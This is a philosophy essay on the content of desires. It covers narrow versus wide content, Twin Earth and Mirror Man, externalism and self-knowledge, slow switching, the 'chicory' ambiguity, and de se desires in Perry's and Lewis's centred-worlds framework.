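Chalmers's main argument for narrow content is that it matches behaviour in cases where wide content does not. Suppose he and his twin both want more water for a pot. They want different liquids, but both go to the sink. Or suppose Bev wants to see Smith and believes he is at the pub, so she goes there. If she had wanted to see Batman instead, she might have stayed at home, because she doesn't know that Smith is Batman. The man she wants to see is the same in both cases, but she thinks of him differently.

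Narrow content also explains what surprises people. In Jackson's version of Twin Earth there is a little H2O, but it is black and tarry. Oscar would be astonished if someone gave him a glass of it, and he wouldn't drink it, even though it is the substance his wide content specifies. A glass of XYZ wouldn't surprise him. One could object that Oscar only ever wanted drinkable water, as Millie perhaps only wanted fresh milk, but that is still a fact about how he thinks of what he wants, and he can think of it that way without knowing any chemistry.

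The table also predicts what someone would say if he learned more. If the third duplicate discovers that his planet's taps have always carried two liquids, he should say that either would have sufficed. But we can't tell from the table whether a desire has been fulfilled. The curious chemist from the last section and his twin have the same table, yet only one of them learns what he wanted to know from an analysis of H2O.

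### Can wide content explain action too?

Externalists can point out that we often describe actions in terms of things outside the person. Oscar is looking for water and his twin is looking for twater, so these seem to be different actions with different explanations. Chalmers replies, following Fodor, that a search counts as a search for water only if thoughts about water cause it. So when we say that Oscar looked for water because he wanted water, we classify what he did but don't explain much about what caused it. Oscar also drinks H2O while his twin drinks XYZ, but that is because of the taps they are using now. The twin would drink H2O if he were in Oscar's kitchen.

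Preti (2000), in *Belief and Desire Under The Elms*, tries to reconcile externalism with the ordinary practice of explaining actions by beliefs and desires. The proposal relies on a distinction between causation and causal explanation. For example, a man with sunburn might wince when someone touches his shoulder. The immediate cause is the state of his skin, and an identical burn from a lamp would hurt just as much. Still, "he has sunburn" is a good explanation of why he winced, even though it implies that the sun caused the burn. In the same way, "he wanted water" could explain what Oscar did even if only his internal state made his arm move.

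The sunburn case shows that wide explanations can be respectable, but it doesn't show that the wide part helps explain anything. It doesn't seem to help explain a single trip to the sink, but it is more useful over a longer period. Suppose the curious chemist is given XYZ by mistake, finds out where it came from, throws it away and travels to Earth for a fresh sample. If we know that he wanted to find out what water is made of, we can predict where his search will end without following every belief he had on the way. An internalist can make the same prediction from the chemist's table and his upbringing, but those two facts together already determine the wide content.

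### The case of Mirror Man

Some philosophers think that there is no useful kind of narrow content. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2020), in *Précis of narrow content*, summarise the case they made in their 2018 book *Narrow Content*. They accept that narrow content exists in a trivial sense, because we could assign the same content to every thought, and duplicates would then always share it. They argue against narrow content that would be useful, for instance by determining, together with the thinker's circumstances, whether a thought is true.

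Their main example is Mirror Man, whose left and right halves, including the halves of his brain, are mirror images. He sees a man called Kit on his left and a wax figure that looks just like Kit on his right. He thinks "Kit is human" with each half of his brain. The two thoughts are exactly alike internally, so any narrow content must be the same for both. They also belong to the same person, at the same time, in the same world. Yet the thought about the man is true and the thought about the wax figure is false, so narrow content can't determine whether a thought is true, even when combined with the person, time and world.

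The argument carries over to desires. Suppose each half of Mirror Man's brain wants "Kit" to wave. The man waves and the wax figure doesn't, so only one of the desires is fulfilled.

In a review titled *Narrow Content*, Chalmers accepts that this refutes the view that narrow contents are sets of ordinary centred worlds, but denies that it supports externalism. The same argument could be used to show that the qualities of a symmetrical galaxy don't fix what a symmetrical thinker in it thinks, but it wouldn't follow that his thoughts depend on something outside the galaxy. According to Chalmers, Mirror Man shows that content can depend on particular things as well as on their qualities, and those things can be inside the head. One desire might be that whatever is causing this experience should wave, and the other that whatever is causing that experience should wave.

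Strictly speaking, duplicates wouldn't share these contents, because each would have his own experiences. But neither the chemistry of their surroundings nor the way their neighbours talk would help determine these contents. That seems to be enough for internalism, which Bourget and Mendelovici (2021) roughly define in *Is Narrow Content’s "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?* as requiring only that a person's internal state determine some kind of content.

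In *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, Jerzak (2020) doubts that Mirror Man is clearly a single agent, and complains that the book largely neglects the use of content to explain and predict behaviour. This is a serious gap, since explaining behaviour is the best reason to believe in narrow content. To predict what Mirror Man will do, we would normally ask what he wants as a whole, and we might never need to assign a separate desire to each half of his brain. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have since conceded that Mirror Man would be no threat on one way of assigning contents to whole agents, although they expect other problems. Their argument makes it hard to insist that exact duplicates share all their narrow contents, but the twins' trips to the kitchen still need a common explanation.

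### Wanting the same thing in two senses

If both kinds of content are real, Oscar and his twin want the same thing in one sense but not in the other. Their desires have the same narrow content, which is why the two behave alike, but different wide contents, which is why different liquids fulfil their desires.

Two people's desires can also be the same in the wide sense but differ in the narrow sense. Suppose a modern chemist on Earth wants to drink H2O and thinks of it by its formula. The same glass would fulfil her desire and Oscar's, so they want the same thing in the wide sense. But her table has H2O in every row. If it turned out that the rivers on Earth had always contained XYZ, Oscar would go on drinking from them and she would have to look elsewhere.

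This also matters in ordinary cases on Earth. Two women in different countries might both want clean water without knowing how much lead is too much. Each would accept what the experts in her own country say. They might buy the same filters and give the same answers to every question about what they want. But if one country's experts allow twice as much lead as the other's, the same tap water could fulfil one woman's desire and not the other's. An assistant that could predict everything both women would do would still have to look up the two limits to determine what to aim for.

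## Can people be wrong about what they want?

If the legal limit for lead helps determine what counts as the "clean" water a woman wants, she can't discover everything about her own desire by thinking. Oscar knows even less about his, since he wants H2O and has never heard of hydrogen. Yet people can normally say what they want without looking anything up. Content externalism seems to imply that they shouldn't be able to, and that Oscar would have to analyse his tap water before he could know what he wanted to drink.

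People may mistake the object of a desire, think they have a desire when they don't, or misjudge how strong a desire is. The externalist arguments concern mistakes about the object. Everyday doubts, such as whether one really wants to move to the city, are more often about whether the desire exists and how strong it is compared with others.

Bernecker (2025), in *Remembering Memory*, argues that under externalism people have privileged knowledge of the content of their thoughts but not of the attitude they take to it. Oscar can tell by introspection that he has in mind that water is wet, and not that snow is white. But when he takes himself to believe it, he can't rule out by introspection that he is merely hoping or considering it. If that is right, externalism leaves people's knowledge of what they desire more secure than their knowledge that they desire it. The two classic arguments against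 externalism imply the opposite.

### From the armchair to the reservoir

McKinsey (1991), in *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access*, argues that externalism conflicts with the idea that people can know their own attitudes, desires included, just by thinking. McKinsey's example is the thought that water is wet. Applied to a desire, the argument runs:

1. Oscar knows, just by thinking, that he wants water.
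2. If externalism is true, he can also work out by thinking that nobody could want water unless their surroundings met some condition, E. Perhaps E is that water exists.
3. So he can deduce E without leaving his armchair.

But nobody can find out what a planet contains just by thinking. This argument is called a reductio because it tries to show that a combination of views leads to an absurd conclusion. It assumes only that people can sometimes find out what they want by thinking, and McKinsey says that they can also be wrong about their desires.

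Burge had already argued in 1988 that a thought can depend on the outside world even if the thinker can't tell this from the thought alone. For example, Oscar could not have existed without his mother, but he can't deduce that she existed just from knowing that he exists. McKinsey replies that all of Oscar's mental states depend on his mother in this sense, so externalism would be trivial if it meant only this. He argues that externalism is interesting only if the idea of wanting water itself implies something about the surroundings, and that people can work out what an idea implies without investigating anything.

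The weak point is step 2. The woman on Dry Earth wants a glass of water, and her planet has none. If her case is possible, E can't be that water exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) describes a weaker version, on which E is that either water exists or a community with the concept of water does. It would still be odd to learn that by reflection alone. But even this version may fail, because a lone chemist might acquire the concept by theorising about H2O. We could stipulate that Oscar knows no chemistry, but nobody has ruled out other ways of acquiring the concept. Until somebody does, Oscar can't deduce much about his surroundings from the fact that he wants water.

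One can also accept both of Oscar's premises but deny that he could learn anything from the deduction. Suppose a woman tests her tap water for lead with a cheap meter, which reads zero. She concludes that the water has no lead in it, and then that the reading is correct. Her logic is fine, but she has no more reason to trust the meter, because she was already trusting it when she drew her first conclusion. Martin Davies and Crispin Wright call this a failure of transmission: her grounds for the premises give her no new grounds for the conclusion, because they count as grounds only if she takes the conclusion for granted. They think that an externalist who grants that Oscar knows what he wants has likewise already assumed that Oscar's surroundings are normal.

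But if Oscar's knowledge rests on an assumption about his surroundings, it no longer looks like armchair knowledge. Wright answers that people may make this assumption by default until they have a serious reason to doubt it. Critics such as Jessica Brown think this concedes the point, since it was already absurd that anyone could have armchair grounds for believing that water exists. Wright's default at least matches how people treat each other's requests. A waiter assumes that a customer who asks for "water" means water, and would doubt this only if something odd happened.

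Even if the reductio succeeded, people might still know their own desires better than others do. Byrne's *Knowing What I Want* distinguishes privileged from peculiar access to one's own mind. People have privileged access if their beliefs about their own minds are more likely to be knowledge than their beliefs about other people's. They have peculiar access if they can learn about their own minds in a way that nobody else could use. A man may have his own way of telling that he is anxious and still be worse at it than his wife. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Byrne's point that the reductio directly threatens only peculiar access. If Oscar had to learn about his desires from evidence, he might still have far more of it than anyone else. An assistant deciding whether to believe a user mainly needs to know how likely she is to be right, so the reductio gives it no reason to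 discount what she says.

### Which liquid does Oscar want now?

On his first morning on Twin Earth, Oscar still wants H2O when he asks for "water". But suppose he never notices the move and spends twenty years drinking XYZ and talking about it with his neighbours. Most externalists think that by the end his word refers to XYZ and he wants XYZ, although nothing in his experience marked the change.

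Philosophers disagree about what has happened to Oscar's old concept of water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, the usual interpretation is that the new concept replaces it. Others, including Burge, think Oscar could have both concepts without being able to tell them apart. What he wants might then depend on the occasion. He would want the local liquid when he asks for water with his lunch, but H2O when he longs to taste the water from his grandmother's well again.

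In *Content and Self-Knowledge*, Boghossian (1989) uses slow switching to argue that Oscar doesn't know his own thoughts. Someone can know that the coin in her hand is a dime without being able to detect every imaginable forgery. But if a lot of counterfeit money is circulating, she has to be able to rule out that her coin is counterfeit, even if she has no idea that counterfeits exist. Most people don't have to rule out that their thoughts are about XYZ, because they never encounter it. Oscar does, because his thoughts have been about water at some times and XYZ at others, and he can't tell by reflection alone which they are about now.

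Boghossian presents the argument as a paradox and doesn't conclude from it that people are ignorant of their own minds. He thinks that internalists face the paradox too. Suppose that a thought is about water rather than gin because of its conceptual role. Nobody can observe that role by inspecting a single thought, so giving up externalism would not by itself explain how Oscar knows that he wants water rather than gin.

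### "I hereby want"

Burge answers that some judgements are true whenever someone makes them. To judge "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet", Oscar has to think that water is wet. On Earth, both the thought and the judgement about it concern H2O, and after twenty years on Twin Earth both concern XYZ. Oscar can't attribute the wrong liquid to his thought, because his judgement contains the thought.

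A person who judges that she is thinking something is thereby thinking it, but Boghossian points out that she can judge that she desires something without desiring it. Saying "I hereby want a drink" doesn't make anyone want one in the way that saying "I hereby promise" normally makes a promise.

Part of Burge's answer still holds, though. When Oscar judges "I want water", he attributes a desire to himself and specifies what it is for. If he has the desire and describes it using the concept it contains, he won't name the wrong liquid, but he can still be wrong about having the desire. Bernecker distinguishes the two kinds of error in roughly this way.

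The protection is weaker for desires that last. Boghossian notes that even a judgement about what one thought a moment ago doesn't make itself true, and people often want the same thing for years. Suppose Oscar is the curious chemist, and as a student on Earth he wanted to know what water is made of. After twenty years on Twin Earth, he says, "I still want to know what water is made of." He can't tell whether his new concept has replaced the old one or he has kept both. If the new one has replaced the old, he now wants to know about XYZ, and he is wrong to say "still". If he has kept both, he may be expressing his old desire with a word that he now mostly uses for another liquid.

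### What Oscar used to want

Boghossian also has an argument from memory. We can adapt it to the chemist as follows:

1. If Oscar has forgotten nothing, he still knows whatever he knew as a student.
2. He has forgotten nothing.
3. He doesn't know now that, as a student, he wanted to find out about water.
4. So he didn't know it as a student either.

A variation in *Deference and Self-Knowledge* makes the third step more convincing. Someone tells the traveller that he has been switched between the planets, but not when. His judgements about his present thoughts still make themselves true, but he can't tell which liquid he was thinking about last year.

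Externalists have attacked the first step by pointing out that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A driver who knows there is a barn nearby may stop knowing it when he enters a district full of fake barn fronts. Peter Ludlow once argued that the content of memories changes with the surroundings. On his view, someone who learned on Earth that people can drown in water will remember on Twin Earth that they can drown in XYZ, which is true. Burge rejects the third step instead. He thinks a properly working memory preserves the old content, so Oscar still knows that he wanted to find out about water, even if he can't distinguish this from having wanted to find out about XYZ.

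Burge's view seems better for desires. On Ludlow's view, the chemist would wrongly remember that, as a student, he wanted to know about a liquid he had never come across at the time. If someone told him the whole story, he could reasonably complain that the flask of XYZ was not what he had set out to analyse. That complaint makes sense only if his old desire has kept its object.

Richardson's recent paper *Slow switching and the psychology of memory* argues that both sides have overlooked what scientists know about memory, and draws on that science to defend externalism with an account of what memories of past episodes represent. Bernecker also rejects the idea that memory makes exact copies. On his account, a memory has to be causally connected to the original thought, but its content need only be similar, and a person can remember something without knowing it. If he is right, the first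 step of the argument is doubtful even for people who have never left Earth. That helps externalists, but it also gives everyone a reason to be cautious about reports of what people used to want.

### Ordinary doubts

People can be unsure what they want in ordinary life, not only in thought experiments like Twin Earth. Byrne observes that if an office worker says he wants a cup of tea, we normally take his word for it. If he says he wants to run the company or stay single forever, we might question whether he does.

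Byrne thinks that people usually find out what they want by considering their options, not by looking inwards. Someone choosing between a sushi bar and an Indian restaurant thinks about the food, the décor and the journey across town. The diner roughly follows the rule "If doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it." Because "desirable" doesn't mean "best", he may also want sushi even if the Indian restaurant is better, and he may not want to have dinner with a bore even if he decides it is the best of several bad options. The rule has exceptions, such as a man lying miserably on his sofa who knows that a bike ride would be lovely but has no desire to go. Byrne thinks the man can tell that he doesn't want to go, because his bicycle is right there and he sees nothing good about staying on the sofa.

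Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, distinguishes working out what to want from finding out what one does want. Her example is Katherine, who isn't sure whether she wants a second child. She lingers over the memory of holding a newborn and feels something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. She asks what is causing these reactions, and the obvious answer is that she wants another child. But she may then notice that the child she imagines is always just like her son, and conclude that she really wants to have him all over again. Lawlor thinks that this kind of inference is common and that no sign guarantees that its conclusion is right. Katherine may feel at ease once she settles on an answer, but some people will settle on any answer just to be done with the question.

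Katherine's first answer would be a mistake about what she wants, and the mistake would not depend on chemistry or on how experts use words. She may also be unsure how strong her desire is. Lawlor imagines that if Katherine never makes up her mind, she might end up saying that she wanted another child, but not enough.

Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, agrees that people sometimes discover their desires by inference but denies that they normally do. In one of his examples, Issa can't decide what to eat. Her roommate Rudy tells her she wants ice cream, because she is always glad when she has it and regrets eating anything else. Issa may now know what she wants, but if she goes to the freezer she is following Rudy's advice more than acting on her desire. On another night she wakes up craving ice cream and needs no evidence that she wants it, because the desire consists in the pleasure she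 takes in imagining it. An assistant that has studied a user's habits would be in Rudy's position. It could correctly tell the user what she wants without making her feel like having it.

Marcus discusses only desires that aim at enjoyment. He thinks people can easily be wrong about these, because they often misjudge how much they will enjoy something. On his view, someone who longs for an affair with a film star and then finds it miserable didn't really want it.

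This seems to go too far, since it is more natural to say that the person got what he wanted and didn't like it. Marcus is more convincing about a diner who looks at a menu and asks "What do I want?" She wants whichever dish she would enjoy most, and she can be wrong about which one that is. But if every disappointment showed that a person had wanted something else, an assistant could refuse any request it expected her to regret and still say it was giving her what she wanted.

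### A shopper orders "chicory"

British people use "chicory" for the pale, tightly packed heads that Americans call "endive", and "endive" for the frilly leaves that Americans call "chicory". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a real-life Twin Earth case, because a Briton and an American who know nothing about salad could be alike in every relevant internal respect and still mean different plants by "chicory". Ludlow argues that words vary like this so often that there is a real possibility of ordinary people switching from one meaning to another without noticing.

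Suppose a shopper in Boston asks an assistant to order "chicory". The assistant could go by local usage, by what she pictures, or by her answer when it shows her photographs of the two plants she might mean and asks which she wants.

| The shopper | Boston usage | Her mental picture | Her answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrived from London last week and often cooks with chicory | frilly leaves | pale heads | pale heads |
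| Left London twenty years ago and now talks like her neighbours | frilly leaves | frilly leaves | frilly leaves |
| American, copying an ingredient from a London cookbook | frilly leaves | none | "whichever the book means" |
| Wants any bitter leaf for a salad | frilly leaves | something leafy | "either" |

Interpreting the newly arrived woman by Boston usage gives the wrong result, and externalists wouldn't recommend it. Like Oscar on his first morning, she still means what she meant at home. Her meaning depends on whose usage she defers to. Sorgiovanni (2015), in *Reconciling Content-Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, states the principle that someone who only partly understands a word can use it to express the experts' concept by deferring to them. The American with the cookbook has lived among Americans all her life, but for this recipe she defers to a British author, so she wants the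 pale heads.

She has no mental picture that could settle the matter. If she did imagine something frilly, she would be wrong about what the recipe calls for, and the assistant shouldn't go by her picture.

Asking works best, but the assistant has to ask the right question. If it asks "Did you want chicory?", every shopper except perhaps the last will say yes, and each will be right whichever plant she means. Such an answer resembles Burge's self-verifying thought, which must be true but doesn't help anyone tell the two liquids apart. The philosopher Ted Parent suggests that whether a person knows what he is thinking depends partly on the purpose at hand. The American knows what she wants well enough to send someone to a shop in London, but not to choose between two trays in Boston.

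Asking someone about a preference can also create it. Byrne's diner may have had no desire to go to the Indian restaurant until his companion asked. If the shopper had no preference before she saw the photographs, her answer doesn't show what she wanted when she placed the order, though for a salad it is usually enough to know what she wants now.

If externalism is true, the assistant may know something about the shopper's desire that she doesn't, namely which plant her word refers to. It can then correct her if she thinks the frilly leaves in her basket are the chicory in her recipe. But it has no reason to send frilly leaves to someone who has seen both photographs, understands the difference and asks for the pale heads. What she means by "chicory" depends partly on whom she is willing to defer to, and she is usually the best person to ask about that. If the American picks the frilly leaves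 because they look nicer, the assistant should tell her that the recipe calls for the other plant and then let her choose. If it can't reach her before the shop closes, it should choose the plant the recipe calls for.

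## What do we want when we want something for "me" or "my family"?

The shopper who ordered chicory could defer to a British cook about which plant she meant, but she can't defer to anyone else about who "me" is in "get me some chicory", because the word refers to whoever says it. "Me" and "my" still make it harder to say what a person wants, because someone can want something to happen to a certain person without realising that he is that person.

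### The shopper with the torn sack

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap. Then Perry realised that the torn sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was that shopper. But he stopped following the trail and straightened the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

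Perry argues that no way of referring to himself other than "I" explains why he stopped. Believing "John Perry is making a mess" would explain it only if he also believed "I am John Perry". A de re belief doesn't explain it either. If he had seen himself in a mirror and taken the reflection for another shopper, he would have believed of John Perry that he was making a mess, but he would have walked faster to catch up. The word "I" is therefore an essential indexical. An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. "Now" can be essential too. A professor who wants to be on time for a noon meeting may know all morning that it starts at noon, but he gets up only when he believes that it starts now.

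Desires raise the same problem. Suppose a climber has hit his head and forgotten who he is. He hears on his radio that a climber called N is lying injured nearby, and that the rescue helicopter has room for one person. He wants the crew to rescue N and leave him behind, not realizing that he is N. If a desire's content is a set of possible worlds (complete ways that everything could be), "they rescue N" and "they rescue me" have the same content for him, because the same worlds make both true. A utility function u(w), which takes a whole world w as input, can't rank one above the other.

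One could object that the climber just doesn't know that two expressions stand for the same person, like Bev, who doesn't know that Smith is Batman. To answer this, we need an example of someone who knows all the ordinary facts.

### Two gods and a good world

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know exactly which possible world they live in. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both gods know all this, but neither knows which of the two he is. They already know every proposition that is true of their world, so what they lack can't be knowledge of another one. (Lewis uses "proposition" for a set of possible worlds.)

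The gods find their world very good and want to live in exactly that world, but neither minds which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more. But he wouldn't want any further proposition to be true, because he already wanted every true proposition to be true.

Lewis concludes that the object of a desire is a property that the person wants to have. The god wants the property of living on the tallest mountain, and someone who wants to be healthy wants the property of being healthy. Desires about oneself as oneself are de se. Lewis treats de dicto desires as a special case of de se desires. For example, someone who wants a certain glue to dissolve in acetone wants the property of living in a world where it does.

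We can put the same idea in terms of the centred worlds that Jackson used for beliefs. Lewis traces them to an example of W. V. Quine's, in which a cat running from a dog wants to get onto a roof. Some possible worlds contain one such cat safe on a roof and another just like it in a dog's jaws, and the cat can't simply want or fear a world like that. It wants to be the cat on the roof. If we mark one cat in each world, we can say the cat wants the worlds in which the marked cat is on a roof. *What Are Centered Worlds?* (Liao 2012) uses Lewis's comparison of a possible world to a map and a centred world to a map with an arrow marked "you are here".

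### From u(w) to u(w, i, t)

Lewis thinks decision theory hardly has to change. The utility function now takes a centred world as its input, so we write u(w, i, t) for how much someone wants to be individual i at time t in world w. The value of an option is still a weighted average.

Lewis applies this to Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library, whom he takes from Perry. Lingens knows that one amnesiac is lost in the Stanford library, where the way out is downstairs, and another is lost in a library at Harvard, where the way out is upstairs. He knows that he is one of the two. In a world where both men go downstairs, the man at Stanford gets out and the man at Harvard does not. If getting out has a utility of 1 and staying lost has a utility of 0, then

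u(w, Stanford man, t) = 1 and u(w, Harvard man, t) = 0.

With u(w), we would have to give that world a single number. Suppose Lingens thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that he is at Stanford. Going downstairs is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 to him and going upstairs is worth 0.3, so he should go down. His uncertainty is about where he is in the world, and he can take it into account with u(w, i, t).

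The t is there because people also care where they are in time. Lewis, writing in the middle of a round of graduate admissions, looks forward to sitting by the fire and thinking "Thank goodness that's over!" He already knows the date on which the work will end, and when that date comes he won't be pleased about the calendar. He wants to be at a time after the end of the work. (A person and a time may not always be enough. Liao points out that a time traveller could be in two places at once, and we would have to say which of the two is marked.)

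### Ann, Bob and the last seat

Ann and Bob are both running for a bus with one free seat, and each thinks "I want to get the last seat". On Lewis's account they want the same property, so their desires have the same centred content:

C = {(w, i, t) : i gets the last seat in w soon after t}.

We can give both of them the same utility function, which is 1 for every centred world in C and 0 for the rest:

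| World | u(w, Ann, t) | u(w, Bob, t) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w₁: Ann gets the seat | 1 | 0 |
| w₂: Bob gets the seat | 0 | 1 |
| w₃: a stranger gets the seat | 0 | 0 |

Ann gets what she wants in a world w exactly when (w, Ann, t) is in C, which is true only in w₁. Bob gets what he wants exactly when (w, Bob, t) is in C, which is true only in w₂. No world fulfils both desires, even though they share a content and a utility function. If Bob instead wanted Ann to have the seat, their desires would have different centred contents, but w₁ would fulfil both.

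*Selfless Desires* (Nolan 2005) describes two patients with amnesia, D and E, who hear that D faces hours of painful surgery. Each wants not to be D. Their desires have the same centred content, but E's is bound to come true and D's can't.

Lewis prefers the shared content because he thinks the point of assigning contents is to describe states of the head and what they cause. Ann and Bob are in similar states, and both run. Perry keeps two things apart: the state a person is in, which all the people who think "I am making a mess" share, and what the person thereby believes, which is different for each of them. Lewis allows that Perry's scheme works as well as his own but doubts that the extra complexity is worth it. For desires it seems to be, because anyone who wants to help Ann has to know that it is Ann who must get the seat. (How an assistant should take over someone else's "I" is a further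 problem.)

None of this supports externalism yet. Ann's and Bob's desires have different satisfaction conditions because Ann and Bob are different people, not because of anything in their surroundings. The same is true of the thoughts of Farkas's two people who each think "I am hungry".

### Worlds without the person who wants

Nolan's main objection to Lewis concerns worlds in which the person with the desire never exists. Nolan prefers a world in which his parents live happily together but never have children to one in which kidnappers torture them to death six months before he would have been conceived. He exists in neither world, so neither contains an i for whom we could calculate u(w, i, t). Ordinary desires about what happens after a person's death don't raise this problem, because the person exists at some time in the world.

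On Lewis's account, someone who wants the Axis powers to have lost the Second World War wants to live in a world where they lost. Lewis accepts this and compares a saintly crusader, who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery, to a snob who would like to live in a better part of town. Nolan replies that wanting there to be no misery is different from wanting not to be in a world that contains it. A defender of Lewis could say that the difference never matters in practice, because anyone making a choice already exists. Nolan grants that Lewis's model is good enough for many purposes but thinks the difference can still show in behaviour. Given the chance never to meet anyone poor, someone who only wanted to be in a world without poverty would probably be keener to take it than someone who wanted there to be no poverty. Nolan admits this is a guess, but it is a plausible one.

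Turner (2009) suggests a repair in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, which is to treat the object of a desire as a function F from people to propositions. If F is the object of "I want to get the last seat", then F(Ann) is the proposition that Ann gets it and F(Bob) is the proposition that Bob gets it. A person's desire fits a world when the proposition F gives for that person is true of that world. The person doesn't have to exist in that world, because we can judge the fit from outside it. This handles Nolan's example of Sadsack, who wishes that he had never existed, because "Sadsack does not exist" is true of many worlds. For "I want there to be peace", F gives the same proposition for everyone.

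This also separates the crusader from the snob. The crusader's F yields "there is no avoidable misery" whoever the crusader is. The snob only wants to avoid living with misery, so the snob's F yields "this person lives in a world without avoidable misery", which is false of any world where that person never exists. We can amend the utility function in the same way, by letting u(w, i, t) be defined even when person i doesn't exist in w. A preference is then selfless, in Nolan's sense, if its utilities depend only on w. Turner grants that this may be a retreat from Lewis's claim that the objects of desires are properties, but it keeps what Lewis needed for Ann and Bob.

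### Could we do without "I"?

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, deny that people need thoughts about themselves as themselves in order to act. In their example, someone is about to shoot François, who ducks under a table. On the usual explanation, he ducks because he wants not to get shot and believes "I am François". On Cappelen and Dever's explanation, which leaves out the "I", he ducks because he believes that François is about to get shot, wants François not to get shot, and believes that François will escape if he ducks.

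The obvious reply is that François wouldn't duck if he had forgotten his name. Cappelen and Dever answer that people may usually work this way, but agents don't have to. They imagine a robot, Robbie, with a map of the world that includes an object labelled R. R is Robbie, but it is represented like any other object on the map. To put a book on a table, Robbie finds the book nearest to R and makes the movements that close the gap. Nothing in the robot represents that R is "me".

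Robbie seems to show that an agent can act without a special kind of belief. But Robbie works only because its builders connected this particular program to the motors that move R. If they copied the program and the map into a second robot without changing the label, that robot would set off as if it were standing where Robbie is. So something still has to serve as "I", even if it is wiring. Cappelen and Dever say that if we call whatever is enough for action "first-personal", the claim that action needs something first-personal becomes true by definition. That is fair, and it means Perry's cases don't prove anything about every possible agent.

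In their 2013 book *The Inessential Indexical*, Cappelen and Dever also argued that Perry shows only that replacing "I" with another expression in an explanation of someone's action can make the explanation false. The same is true of ordinary names in what philosophers call opaque contexts. This may fully account for the case of the climber, but it is less convincing for the two gods, who know all the names and descriptions. If one of them wants to be the god on the tallest mountain, we can't explain his desire by saying that he wants the manna-thrower to live there, since he already knows that the manna-thrower does and wanted that before. Perry (2022) still maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that there are.

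For Ann and Bob, not much depends on who is right. Even without centred contents, we can say that Ann wants Ann to get the seat and Bob wants Bob to get it. That gives the right satisfaction conditions but leaves out what the two have in common.

### Three ways to mean "my family"

Besides the de re reading of "my family" (these people, Daniel and Ruth), there are two readings that the label "de dicto" runs together. The woman might mean whoever stands in a certain relation to her. Or she might mean whoever fits a description that doesn't mention her, such as "the people who live at 14 Mill Lane", which is roughly how a water company would understand a family. Ten years later, Ruth is away at university, Daniel has moved out after the divorce, and the woman lives with her adopted son and a lodger:

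| Who has to have clean water? | These people | Whoever is related to me in this way | Whoever lives at 14 Mill Lane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | yes | yes | no |
| Daniel | yes | no | no |
| The adopted son | no | yes | yes |
| The lodger | no | no | yes |

We can express the second reading with u(w, i, t), since the function can depend on who belongs to i's family. We still have to ask whether she means her family at the time of the request or at the time they drink the water.

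Lewis treats the first reading as a version of the second. On his view, an attitude is about a particular person if the thinker picks that person out by a relation of acquaintance, such as seeing him or having heard of him, that can carry information about him to the thinker. So the woman wants something for Daniel by wanting it for the man she is acquainted with in a certain way.

Ninan, in *Self-Location and Other-Location*, argues that this fails for wishes about how things might have been. Suppose that after the divorce the woman wishes she had never met Daniel. On Lewis's account, she seems to wish that the man she met were someone she had never met, which is impossible. But her wish makes sense. Choosing a different relation wouldn't help, because she can wish that whatever relation connects her to Daniel didn't hold.

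Putting Daniel himself into the content causes a problem, because people sometimes take one man for two. In an example Ninan takes from Quine, Ralph sees a man in a brown hat and later a grey-haired man on a beach, and doesn't realise they are the same man. Ralph can imagine the two of them fighting, although one man can't fight himself. Ninan therefore proposes marking several individuals in each world, one for the thinker and one for each individual the thinker is acquainted with. Ralph's worlds would have two marks for the man he takes for two. The woman's utility function would become u(w, i, t, d, r), with d and r marking Daniel and Ruth. She could then rank worlds in which she and Daniel never meet by how well his life goes.

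As in the Twin Earth cases, what is in her head doesn't determine which man d stands for. Lewis agrees that whether an attitude is about a particular individual depends partly on facts outside the attitude.

### The child somebody swapped

Lewis remarks that he could want a cat but no particular cat, or he could want a particular cat, Bruce. A perfect duplicate of Bruce would satisfy only the first desire. To test whether a parent's desires are like the second, suppose somebody takes Ruth to a house with lead pipes one night and leaves an exact duplicate in her bed. The duplicate drinks clean water, and Ruth's mother notices nothing. But she wanted Ruth to be safe, and Ruth isn't. If she found out, she would want Ruth back, even though the duplicate has every trait she loves in Ruth.

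An opponent could say that the mother wants safety for whichever girl she gave birth to and brought up. That description fits Ruth and not the duplicate, so the swap doesn't rule it out. But suppose the mother learns that the hospital mixed up two babies and that Ruth isn't the girl she gave birth to. She may also start to worry about the other girl, but she would hardly stop wanting Ruth to be safe. The opponent could shorten the description to "the girl I brought up". But the mother could still wish that a kinder family had brought Ruth up, and care how Ruth's life would have gone with them.

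Philosophers of love have tried to explain why the people we love are irreplaceable. If we loved people just for their qualities, it would be reasonable to exchange them for someone with better ones, and Robert Nozick thought that being willing to do this is incompatible with love. Niko Kolodny holds that the reason for loving someone is the relationship one has with them. This explains why the duplicate can't replace Ruth on the first morning, since the duplicate and the mother have no history together. But the relationship can be why the mother cares about Ruth without being part of what she wants for her, so it doesn't follow that she only wants safety for whoever has the right relationship with her. If the duplicate stayed for ten years, the mother would presumably come to love her too, and would then worry about both girls.

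Not every desire for "my" something is like this. Most people who want their umbrella back would accept another just like it, but only some people would accept a copy of a lost wedding ring.

### This sample or this kind

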